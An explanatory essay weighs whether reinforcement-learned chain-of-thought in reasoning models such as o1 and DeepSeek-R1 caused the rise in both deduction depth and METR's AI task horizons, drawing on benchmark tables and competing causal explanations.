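# Did reinforcement-learned chain-of-thought cause the gains in both deduction depth and AI task horizons?

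## What exactly is the claim, and what would test it?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Laboratories first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then prepare it for use in later stages. In 2024 and 2025, laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepSeek added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning, its chain of thought, and receives a reward when its final answer passes a check. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the earliest of these models, which are called reasoning models.

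Two measures of ability rose over the same period. Models followed longer chains of deduction, and AI agents, which are models that software connects to tools such as a command line, finished programming tasks that take people longer than the tasks agents could finish before. The claim that the new training stage caused both gains means that both measures would have ended up well below where they did if the laboratories had left this stage out and done everything else the same.

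Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a good final result, whatever steps led to it. The claim is ambiguous because a laboratory can apply this method both to maths problems and to tasks such as repairing a code repository with tools. The claim concerns training on questions with checkable answers, which made chains of thought long. Training agents on multi-step tasks with tools is a rival explanation, even where the algorithm is identical. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) suggest that outcome-based reinforcement learning may explain why agents improved faster after 2024, but they mean training that makes models better at taking many actions in sequence. Their suggestion supports the rival explanation at least as much as the claim.

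### Deduction depth

Deduction depth is the number of inference steps in sequence that a proof needs. Here is a puzzle in invented words, so that knowledge of the world gives no help. Nora is a dax, and Nora is a pell. Four rules hold:

1. Every dax is a fep.
2. Anyone who is both a fep and a pell is a lorp.
3. No lorp is a tiv.
4. Anyone who is not a tiv is a zem.

Is Nora a zem? She is a dax, so she is a fep. She is a fep and a pell, so she is a lorp. Because she is a lorp, she is not a tiv, and because she is not a tiv, she is a zem. Each step after the first depends on the result of the one before it, so the depth is 4.

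Depth differs from the total number of rule applications. Suppose the puzzle said only that Nora is a morr and that every morr is a pell. The proof would then take five applications, but the depth would stay at 4 because the extra one can run in parallel with the first. If every step beyond the first level joined two premises that each had to be derived separately, a proof of depth 4 would contain 15 applications.

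Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, generate puzzles of this kind by program. The program starts from a conclusion and works backwards, inventing fresh predicates for the premises, until the proof tree reaches the chosen depth. In the standard setting it does this for four candidate conclusions, then breaks three of the trees by removing or negating one axiom in each. The model has to name the conclusion that still follows. Guessing scores 25%, and since the broken trees were built to the same depth as the intact one, a model cannot pick the answer by the length of its chain. (Confusingly, Wang and colleagues call proof depth the "horizon". In what follows that word refers only to the human-time measure below.)

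A model's depth is the largest depth at which its accuracy stays above a stated threshold, and it is very sensitive to the error rate per step. If a model gets each step wrong 2% of the time, independently, it stays above 90% accuracy up to depth 5. At 1% it reaches depth 10, and at 0.1% it reaches depth 105. Real errors are hardly independent, but the arithmetic shows how a small improvement in per-step accuracy can produce a large jump in depth without any new kind of reasoning.

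### Task horizon

The second measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled people to do software tasks against the clock and took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. The shortest take seconds (which of four files is a shell script?), while one of the longer ones, speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-card code, takes eight hours. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked the result as a success or a failure. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve:

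$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $P$ is the agent's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracketed term is zero and $P$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

A hypothetical agent with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.6 has only a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, so it is far from dependable at that length. A 240-minute task is two doublings above the horizon, which lowers the agent's chance to σ(−1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, the argument of σ must be about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below 60 minutes, or about 12 minutes long. This fivefold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

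The measure does not use the time the agent takes. It does not use release dates either, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR computes each horizon from successes and failures, and the trend appears only when someone plots the horizons against release dates. Nguyen and Fithian also refitted the data with a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log time. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for an AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This complicates any argument from timing, because the frontier crossed much of that range between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and o1 (about 39). Some of the apparent surge around the first reasoning models could be a property of the task suite, though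 Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend.

The time a task takes a person also doesn't measure how many inference steps it requires. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and saw that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A task that requires very little deduction can still take a long time because it is fiddly or because the person lacks context.

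### One round of outcome-based reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best public example because DeepSeek-AI (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no preliminary stage of imitating human-written solutions.

Each round begins with a question whose answer a program can check. The model writes 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought, and random sampling makes the answers differ. The program compares each final answer with the known one or, for a coding problem, runs the code against test cases. The model gets one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer where the prompt template specifies, but nothing grades the reasoning itself.

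Next comes the comparison with the group. If answer $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Without the format component, 4 right answers out of 16 give a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets about +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question gives the update no direction, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

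Finally, the training program changes the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. It clips the size of the change and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The next round uses answers from the updated model.

DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such updates, each on 32 questions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although no term in the reward favored length. After about 8,200 updates, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy and length both jumped. That looks like decent evidence that room to write caused some of the gain in accuracy.

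R1-Zero is still an imperfect test of the claim. AIME problems test knowledge and ingenuity as well as long deduction, so the scores are at best a proxy for depth. The training questions also mixed mathematics, logic and code, and better coding could help an agent even if its deduction did not improve. DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret than R1-Zero because DeepSeek-AI added rewards for helpfulness and supervised training on curated conversations.

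*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR's tasks were all automatically scorable, "a domain where RL works best". Horizons on such tasks might therefore rise faster than ability at work that a program can't score.

### Why written steps add computation

The argument that chains of thought allow deeper deduction rests on how a transformer, the network design behind these models, computes. To produce a token, the network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. A model that answers the Nora puzzle immediately must make all four inferences in that pass. It may well manage four, but presumably not four hundred that each depend on the one before. If the model first writes "Nora is a fep", it adds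 an intermediate result to the text, and the next pass can start from there.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this intuition into theorems. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, if the size of its internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each result feeds the next. Fairly shallow networks succeeded when they wrote out the steps, but networks that didn't needed great depth or failed.

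These theorems are about what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training finds that setting. For reinforcement learning to have caused the gains, it would have to have helped find it.

A similar pattern appears in ordinary language models. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three instruction-tuned models with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model scored 90.5% either way on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and 28.7 points lower on short Python functions when it had to reason first. As problems required more steps, accuracy fell without written reasoning but stayed nearly flat with it. The study is small and sorts benchmarks by depth only roughly, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the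 impossibility theorem behind it applies only to prompts longer than any machine could store.

None of those three models had a separate reasoning phase like o1's. Written steps can deepen deduction in a model that is only prompted to produce them, so the new training can have contributed only by making the steps longer or more reliable. Older agents also wrote out steps. METR's scaffolds, the software that gives an agent its tools and runs its loop of actions, let models plan in text before each command and return each command's output as text. The older agents therefore had plenty of serial computation, even without training in long reasoning.

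### Four ways to connect the gains

Suppose first that reinforcement learning raised each measure separately. It might have taught models to notice and fix their own mistakes, which would help them both complete long proofs and recover from failed commands. Depth and horizon would then share a common cause, and neither would affect the other. Kwa and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this when they classified 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and 2 of the o1 failures, while errors of reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6 and 7. The o1 failures happened on harder tasks, so the two sets are not quite comparable, but the visible change was in recovery from error, with hardly any in inference.

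Alternatively, training could have lengthened horizons by increasing deduction depth. An engineer who traces a crash to a function, the function to a setting and the setting to a faulty installer is making a chain of deductions. An agent that fails at the third deduction fails the task, while a model with greater depth would complete it. If depth works this way, anything that increases it should lengthen horizons, even without reinforcement learning.

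The two gains could also have separate causes that happened to arrive in the same months. Reasoning training would explain the gain in deduction depth, and better scaffolds, larger pretraining runs or agent-specific training would explain the longer task horizons.

Alternatively, several changes may have come together and be impossible to separate. A new model can differ from its predecessor in pretraining, reinforcement learning and practice with tools all at once, and evaluators may also test it differently. Kwa and colleagues ran most models on one basic scaffold but gave o1-preview and o1 different ones, because the two "seemed to struggle with tool use" and with acting as agents generally. The scaffold for o1 had the model propose six possible commands, scored each of them twice and ran the best. Any difference between o1 and GPT-4o on METR's chart could therefore reflect the scaffolds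 as well as the models. The changes may also work only in combination, in which case no division of the credit among them would be right, even if we knew everything that had changed.

### Why two rising curves prove little

Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will correlate strongly. If depth and horizon each doubled on a regular schedule for unrelated reasons, their logarithms would correlate perfectly. According to figures that Kwa and colleagues cite, the compute used to train leading models also doubled every 6 to 10 months, so it would correlate with both measures just as strongly.

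If deduction depth and task horizons both started rising faster at the same time, that would be better evidence than both merely rising, but it would still be only one event. Twenty models from before and after the speedup would not be twenty independent confirmations, because the later models also share everything else that changed in the industry at that time. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and said they could not tell whether the faster trend was noise.

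What can separate the four accounts is evidence on which they disagree.

| | Timing | Removing the chain of thought | Deduction training, tested on agent tasks | Models with one kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Both measures speed up when reasoning models arrive | Both can fall, by unrelated amounts | Some gain, out of step with the depth gained | Reasoning training alone raises both |
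| Depth as the route | Depth rises before the horizon or together with it | Horizon falls with depth, most on tasks heavy in inference | The more depth gained, the longer the horizon | Deduction training alone lengthens horizons; agent training that leaves depth unchanged does not |
| Separate causes | Two changes of pace, close together by accident | Depth falls and the horizon largely holds | Little or no gain | Reasoning training raises only depth; agent training raises only the horizon |
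| Inseparable bundle | Both jump at the same releases | Both may fall, with no way to apportion the loss | A result for the experiment that need not hold for released models | No released model offers a clean comparison |

Timing is the weakest of these tests, since all four accounts are consistent with the two measures jumping together. But if task horizons clearly began growing faster before deduction depth did, greater depth cannot have caused that acceleration.

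Removing the chain of thought is a real intervention, but it takes away more than reinforcement learning added, because older models also wrote plans. A model trained for months to reason in writing may also do worse without written reasoning than a model that never depended on it. And an agent can still do some reasoning in its code comments.

The cleanest test would train one base model on deduction alone and compare its performance on the same agent tasks, in the same scaffold, before and after training. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way, but tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning, none of which involves using tools. Even if a model that small showed no improvement on agent tasks, this would be weak evidence against the claim, because weaknesses other than deduction depth might be limiting its performance.

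Among released models, the most useful evidence would be a pair in which one model has deep deduction and an ordinary task horizon, and the other has ordinary deduction and a long horizon. Such a pair would count heavily in favour of separate causes. More probably, reasoning training and other changes both contributed. Their shares of the growth in horizons should be measured in doublings, because horizons grow by multiplication. If horizons rose from 10 minutes to 80, and reasoning training alone would have raised them to 20, it contributed one of the three doublings. This calculation assumes that the other changes would have multiplied the horizon by the same factor without reasoning training.

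## Did deduction depth jump when reasoning models arrived?

An early comparison, *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), came out in February 2025, five months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of o1. It tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle describes a row of two to six houses whose occupants differ in two to six attributes, such as name, drink and hobby, and gives clues like "the person who likes milk is Eric". A model solves a puzzle only if it fills in every cell of the grid correctly.

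A program generates each puzzle by picking a random solution, listing the clues that are true of it, and removing clues as long as a solver confirms that the remaining ones still allow only one solution. Because the solution is random, knowledge of the world doesn't help solve the puzzle.

Lin and colleagues did not control deduction depth. They measured difficulty by the number of ways to fill in the grid, which is $(N!)^M$ for $N$ houses and $M$ attributes. That is 1,296 for three houses with four attributes, and about 3 trillion for five houses with six. They also ran a standard logic solver, Z3, on each puzzle and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to back up. A puzzle with no such conflicts can usually be solved by plain forward deduction, while one with many requires suppositions that turn out false. Both measures are about search, and a large grid may need many short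 deductions but no long one, so these scores are only indirect evidence about depth.

The table gives the percentage of grids solved, by the number of possible ways to fill them in.

| | All puzzles | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
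| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, best of 128 tries | 69.1 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |

Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v2.5, which scored 22.1%. They did not test the newer DeepSeek-V3, which would have been the natural comparison for R1 because the two share a base model.

Time alone can't explain the gap, because Anthropic released this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, a month after o1-preview, and it scored half as high. Size doesn't explain it either, since Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model without reasoning training in the test, solved 1.5% of the puzzles in the 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ range. The comparison slightly favors o1, because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result, but R1 scored nearly the same without that advantage.

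For the last row of the table, Lin and colleagues sampled 128 answers from GPT-4o for each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any of them was right. The smallest grids can have as few as four possible solutions, so 128 samples come close to trying them all. But GPT-4o also solved 92.9% of the grids with thousands of possible solutions, more than o1-preview solved in one try. GPT-4o could evidently write a correct solution to most of these puzzles, but it rarely did so and couldn't identify which attempt was correct. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers, which needs no answer key, raised its overall score only to 38%. So part of what looks like a new ability in o1 is better reliability, though on the largest grids even 128 tries left GPT-4o far behind.

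The reasoning models also wrote much more. o1-preview produced about 5,350 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o produced roughly 540 visible tokens. On puzzles with fewer than 20 solver conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 tokens per conflict. Past 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had reached its capacity.

### Puzzles with a fixed depth

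The invented-word puzzles of Wang and colleagues come much closer to measuring depth. Breaking three of the four proof trees leaves one right answer only because each tree has predicates that appear nowhere else. In the puzzle about Nora, if the program changes "Nora is a pell" to "Nora is not a pell", the rule that made her a lorp no longer applies. No other rule leads to "lorp", so nobody can prove that she is a zem. If the trees shared predicates, another chain of rules might still prove it, and the puzzle would have two right answers.

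The program breaks an axiom chosen at random from the whole tree, so checking only the first or last link doesn't help a model. The program also adds a few distracting rules. To reject a candidate properly, a model has to follow the candidate's proof down to the gap, which takes about as much work as confirming the right candidate.

Wang and colleagues can also vary the logic while holding depth constant. The simplest of their five settings has only if-then rules. The other four add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn, each keeping the earlier additions. An "or" rule, for example, might be "every dax is a fep or a tiv", so the model must rule out one possibility before it can use the other.

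Six existing models attempted 30 puzzles at each even depth from 4 to 32 in the richest setting, with an output limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-4o fell to near-random accuracy by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-397B) did better but declined markedly beyond depth 12. The best of them, Qwen3.5-397B, still scored about 40% at depth 28 and stayed above chance at depth 32.

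With four options per puzzle, a model could reach that 40% by solving only a fifth of the puzzles and guessing on the rest. With only 30 puzzles, 40% is 12 right answers, and pure guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The result is more believable because Qwen3.5 also stayed above chance at greater depth, but the exact figure is still unreliable.

DeepSeek-V3.1 complicates the claim that reasoning training increased deduction depth. Wang and colleagues ran it without a thinking phase, and it still got much deeper than GPT-4o. Better pretraining may explain the difference, but reasoning training may too. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 as one model with thinking and non-thinking modes, so reasoning training had shaped the weights used in both. The test can't separate these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of model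 age, since GPT-4o is the oldest of the six models and Qwen3.5 is among the newest.

### Depth, length and the size of a proof

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests how deep a deduction eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026 can handle. Its benchmark, ProLong, consists of small programs in Prolog, a programming language whose statements are facts and logical rules. Most of the programs use meaningless symbols, but the paper translates one into an office-policy question about whether Alice may open the HR portal. She needs training and approval. Approval requires an authorised system and a verified employee, verification requires a background check, and the background check requires a confirmed identity.

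Each predicate has exactly one rule, so the model never has to choose between routes or backtrack. There are 100 programs at every even depth from 0 to 22. Each program has one query that follows from it and one that doesn't, so guessing scores 50%. The generator makes the query that doesn't follow by altering a single fact that the proof needs.

All eight models scored near 100% at the shallowest depths, and most approached chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, staying accurate to depth 16 before falling to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 to depth 12, but it dropped sharply between 14 and 16 and was near chance at 22.

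ProLong includes no models without reasoning training, so it can't show whether deduction depth jumped when reasoning models arrived. The models it tested differed widely in depth, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee any particular depth. Correct answers also overstate what the models could prove. As problems got harder, many models increasingly answered "unprovable" regardless of the query, and always giving that answer scores 50% on a balanced test. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the unprovable ones, but its reasoning summary named the altered fact in only 34 of those cases.

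Every rule and fact in a ProLong program belongs to the proof, so deeper problems are also longer. The median prompt is 133 tokens at depth 0, 2,543 at depth 10 and about 62,000 at depth 22, and the correlation between depth and prompt length is 0.97. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues put both into a regression, length accounted for nearly all of the decline in performance, but the two variables are too closely correlated for that split to mean much.

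They therefore ran a second experiment. They built 50 programs of maximum depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different levels of the same program. A query near the bottom needs a short proof and a query at the top a long one, while the text stays the same. They tried this on four open models, whose average accuracies were:

| Depth of query | Original test | Same programs throughout |
|---|---|---|
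| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Burying a depth-0 question, which needs no chain of rules, in a program of about 2,600 tokens lowered the models' scores by 14 points. Increasing the depth from 0 to 10 inside those programs lowered scores by another 17, so length and depth had similar effects. The experiment stops at depth 10, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 fails at depth 20, where the text is nearly twenty times as long.

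The shared programs also leave depth confounded with the number of steps. Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains, but most rules have two or more conditions, so the proofs branch. The median program has 95 rules at depth 10 and over 2,400 at depth 22. To have a 90% chance of applying 95 rules without a mistake, a model must err less than once in about 900 applications. For 2,400 rules, it must err less than once in about 23,000. Depth roughly doubles, but the required error rate falls by a factor of 25. Much of the collapse could come from the number of steps, most of which could run in parallel.

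The output limit explains only some of the failures. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the Qwen models up to 82,000. The two Qwen3.5 models often ran out before they answered, even at depth 10, so their scores partly reflect the limit. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, well below the limit. At depth 22 a program contains nearly 9,000 rules and facts, so these models can't have written out the whole proof.

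### Where reasoning models did not pull ahead

The clearest contrary evidence comes from LogicTree, a set of deduction problems that He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, generate from seven rules of inference. They fill the logical skeleton with unrelated everyday statements, so a premise may assert that if coral reefs need light, olive oil is ideal for frying. Depth runs from 1 to 8. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, with averages over all eight depths:

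| | Depth 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 96 | 83 | 66 | 46 | 25 | 7 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 76 | 61 | 36 | 19 | 7 | 44 |
| o4-mini | 74 | 64 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 60 | 28 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| o3-mini | 66 | 56 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini barely beat GPT-4o, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. With a threshold of 50%, all three have a depth of 2. At depths 7 and 8, every existing reasoning model scored below 20%, except Qwen3-235B at depth 7. A 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained on LogicTree problems scored 31% at both depths.

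He and colleagues attribute o4-mini's result to caution. The correct answer is always "true" or "false", but the prompt also permits "unknown", which o4-mini chose often. When it did commit to an answer, it was right much more often than other models. Caution only partly excuses the result, because the premises always settle the question and a model that answers "unknown" has still failed to find the proof. On ProLong, a model that gives up and answers "unprovable" is right half the time, whereas on LogicTree giving up is always wrong. The same behaviour can therefore make a model look mediocre on ProLong and hopeless on LogicTree.

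The number of questions also grows with depth. LogicTree problems include questions about intermediate conclusions as well as the final one, and the hardest problems have seven sub-questions. In training, He and colleagues rewarded an answer as correct only if every sub-answer matched. If they scored the test the same way, a model that got each of seven sub-answers right 80% of the time, independently, would score only 21%. Some of the steep decline may come from this rule.

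LogicTree also tested a pair that ZebraLogic lacks, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which were released about a month apart. R1 averaged 44% accuracy and V3 9%. Most of that difference probably has a cause other than depth, because the gap is already 46 points at depth 1, where there is hardly any chain to follow. V3 also does worse there than GPT-4o, which suggests that it had trouble with the format or tended to answer "unknown". The drop in accuracy as depth increases is more informative. At depth 3, R1 kept about 72% of its depth-1 accuracy and V3 kept 13%. So R1 does seem able to follow longer chains than V3, though the averages exaggerate its advantage.

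Small reasoning models also do poorly when they have to write out a full proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write proofs in a simple logical notation, which a program then checked line by line. On one of the harder tasks, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, and o4-mini consistently ranked in the bottom half, below both R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. OpenAI had advertised 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, so high scores in competition mathematics evidently don't carry over to every kind of deduction.

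Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that a large reasoning model did far better than other models on an easier proof-writing task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek-V3.1 49% and GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning phase, 35%. The same three models score within four points of each other on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, so a benchmark that most models have nearly mastered can hide a large difference in deduction.

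One model can also have very different limits on different tasks, so any measure of deduction depth needs to specify the task. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tests five models on three families of problems, varying the number of sequential steps. On two families, the strongest models still had meaningful accuracy at 50 steps. On the third, every model's accuracy collapsed by step 5, and the best model fell to 50% at about 4.7 steps. Of all correct answers, 14.5% followed faulty reasoning, most often in the hardest family.

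### A jump above what trend?

For the large reasoning models, a jump fits the evidence better than a steady rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near GPT-4o on ZebraLogic, but it should have scored near o1-preview if all models had been improving together. The difference between R1's and V3's rates of decline also supports a jump, though V3's strange start makes this evidence less certain.

But the jump appeared only on some tasks and in some models. It was largest on big grid puzzles, where it helps to test an assumption and drop it if it fails. On LogicTree it was modest for R1 and nearly absent for o3-mini and o4-mini. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers without a thinking phase improved too, for reasons that are unclear. None of the tests separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other changes companies made to their models.

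These comparisons are also between models from the same period, so they don't show whether depth departed from its earlier trend. Nobody has published a single depth test run on models from 2019 to 2026, and the old tests are too shallow to measure recent models. Al-Negheimish and colleagues note that ProofWriter (2021) and ProntoQA (2023), two benchmarks of deduction from written rules, stopped at five steps, and that models of the time already struggled. Four open models of 2026 averaged 98% at depth 4 on ProLong. Depth has clearly risen over those years, but the problems differ too much to show when it rose or whether the rise was smooth.

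The test by Wang and colleagues comes closest to tracking deduction depth over time, with six models from 2024 to 2026 on identical puzzles. But six models and 30 puzzles per depth are too few to show a change of pace, and only GPT-4o predates the reasoning models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cover many more models, but the oldest dates from late 2024, after o1-preview came out.

Another candidate supplies the right kind of number. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, found that a model's success rate falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps $L$ in the solution:

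$$P(L) = e^{-L/L_0}$$

The constant $L_0$ ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which corresponds to getting each step right 54% and 98.8% of the time. This gap doesn't show progress over time, because both models date from 2024 or 2025 and the Llama model has only 3 billion parameters. One could plot $L_0$ against release dates, as METR does with task horizons.

Someone could still collect much of the missing data on deduction depth. Wang and colleagues have put their code on GitHub, and the weights of GPT-2, the 2019 model at the start of METR's series, are public. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so it could attempt only shallow puzzles, but those are presumably the only ones it could solve. Until someone runs such a test, there is no doubling time for deduction depth to compare with that of task horizons.

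## Did task horizons speed up at the same time?

Estimates of the doubling time for task horizons vary with the models and tasks included in the fit, but the claim depends on when growth sped up. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so if horizons were already growing faster in spring 2024, the release of reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

METR has measured many leading models twice because it changed its task suite in January 2026. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals for the models in METR's comparison of the old and new results.

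| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 5 (3 to 10) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | about 18 | |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | yes | about 22 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | no | nearly 30 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | about 39 | |
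| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | yes | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | yes | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | yes | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The biggest early increase in this series came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without a reasoning phase. It came out five weeks after GPT-4o and had about twice its horizon. o1-preview's horizon was only about a fifth longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and in October it was surpassed by the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also not a reasoning model.

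The order was reversed on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, where o1-preview solved 71% and the October Claude solved 36%. Just when reasoning models arrived, the model that was better at deduction had the shorter horizon. One pair of models can't settle much, especially since METR (2026) puts the usual error in horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and only a bit less when comparing two models. o1-preview also struggled with tools. Still, the pair is some evidence against the idea that greater depth leads directly to longer horizons.

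### Two revisions and a ceiling

METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and it also changed 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let an agent pass without doing the work. METR also moved its runs to different evaluation software, which made little difference to most horizons. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has timed people on only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest.

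METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. On the new suite the older ones mostly did worse and the newer ones better, so the trend got steeper:

| Doubling time in days | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| All models since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Models since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Models since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figure for the whole series hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

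Comparing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5, released 560 days later, shows how the revision changed the slope. On the original suite, the horizon rose from 9.2 minutes to 289, about five doublings, or one every 113 days. On the expanded suite, it rose from 5 minutes to 320, six doublings, or one every 93 days. Most of the extra doubling comes from the change in GPT-4o's horizon. Only ratios count on a logarithmic scale, so taking about four minutes off GPT-4o's horizon steepened the line six times as much as adding 31 minutes to that of Opus 4.5.

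The evidence for an acceleration is therefore sensitive to small changes in the scores of old models. On the original suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 overlapped widely with the interval for the whole series, which ran from 162 to 223 days. On the expanded suite, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days, so the two no longer overlap. The 89-day figure is even less certain. METR gave no interval for it, and it rests on about nine models, because two of the 11 record-setting models METR counted on the expanded suite are versions of GPT-4 from 2023.

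The older models' horizons also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time barely predicts difficulty. Some of their estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. But they also computed an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). This makes it less likely that the weak relationship between human time and difficulty in that range produced the shape of METR's line, although a fit that close across so many doublings could still hide a small distortion around 2024.

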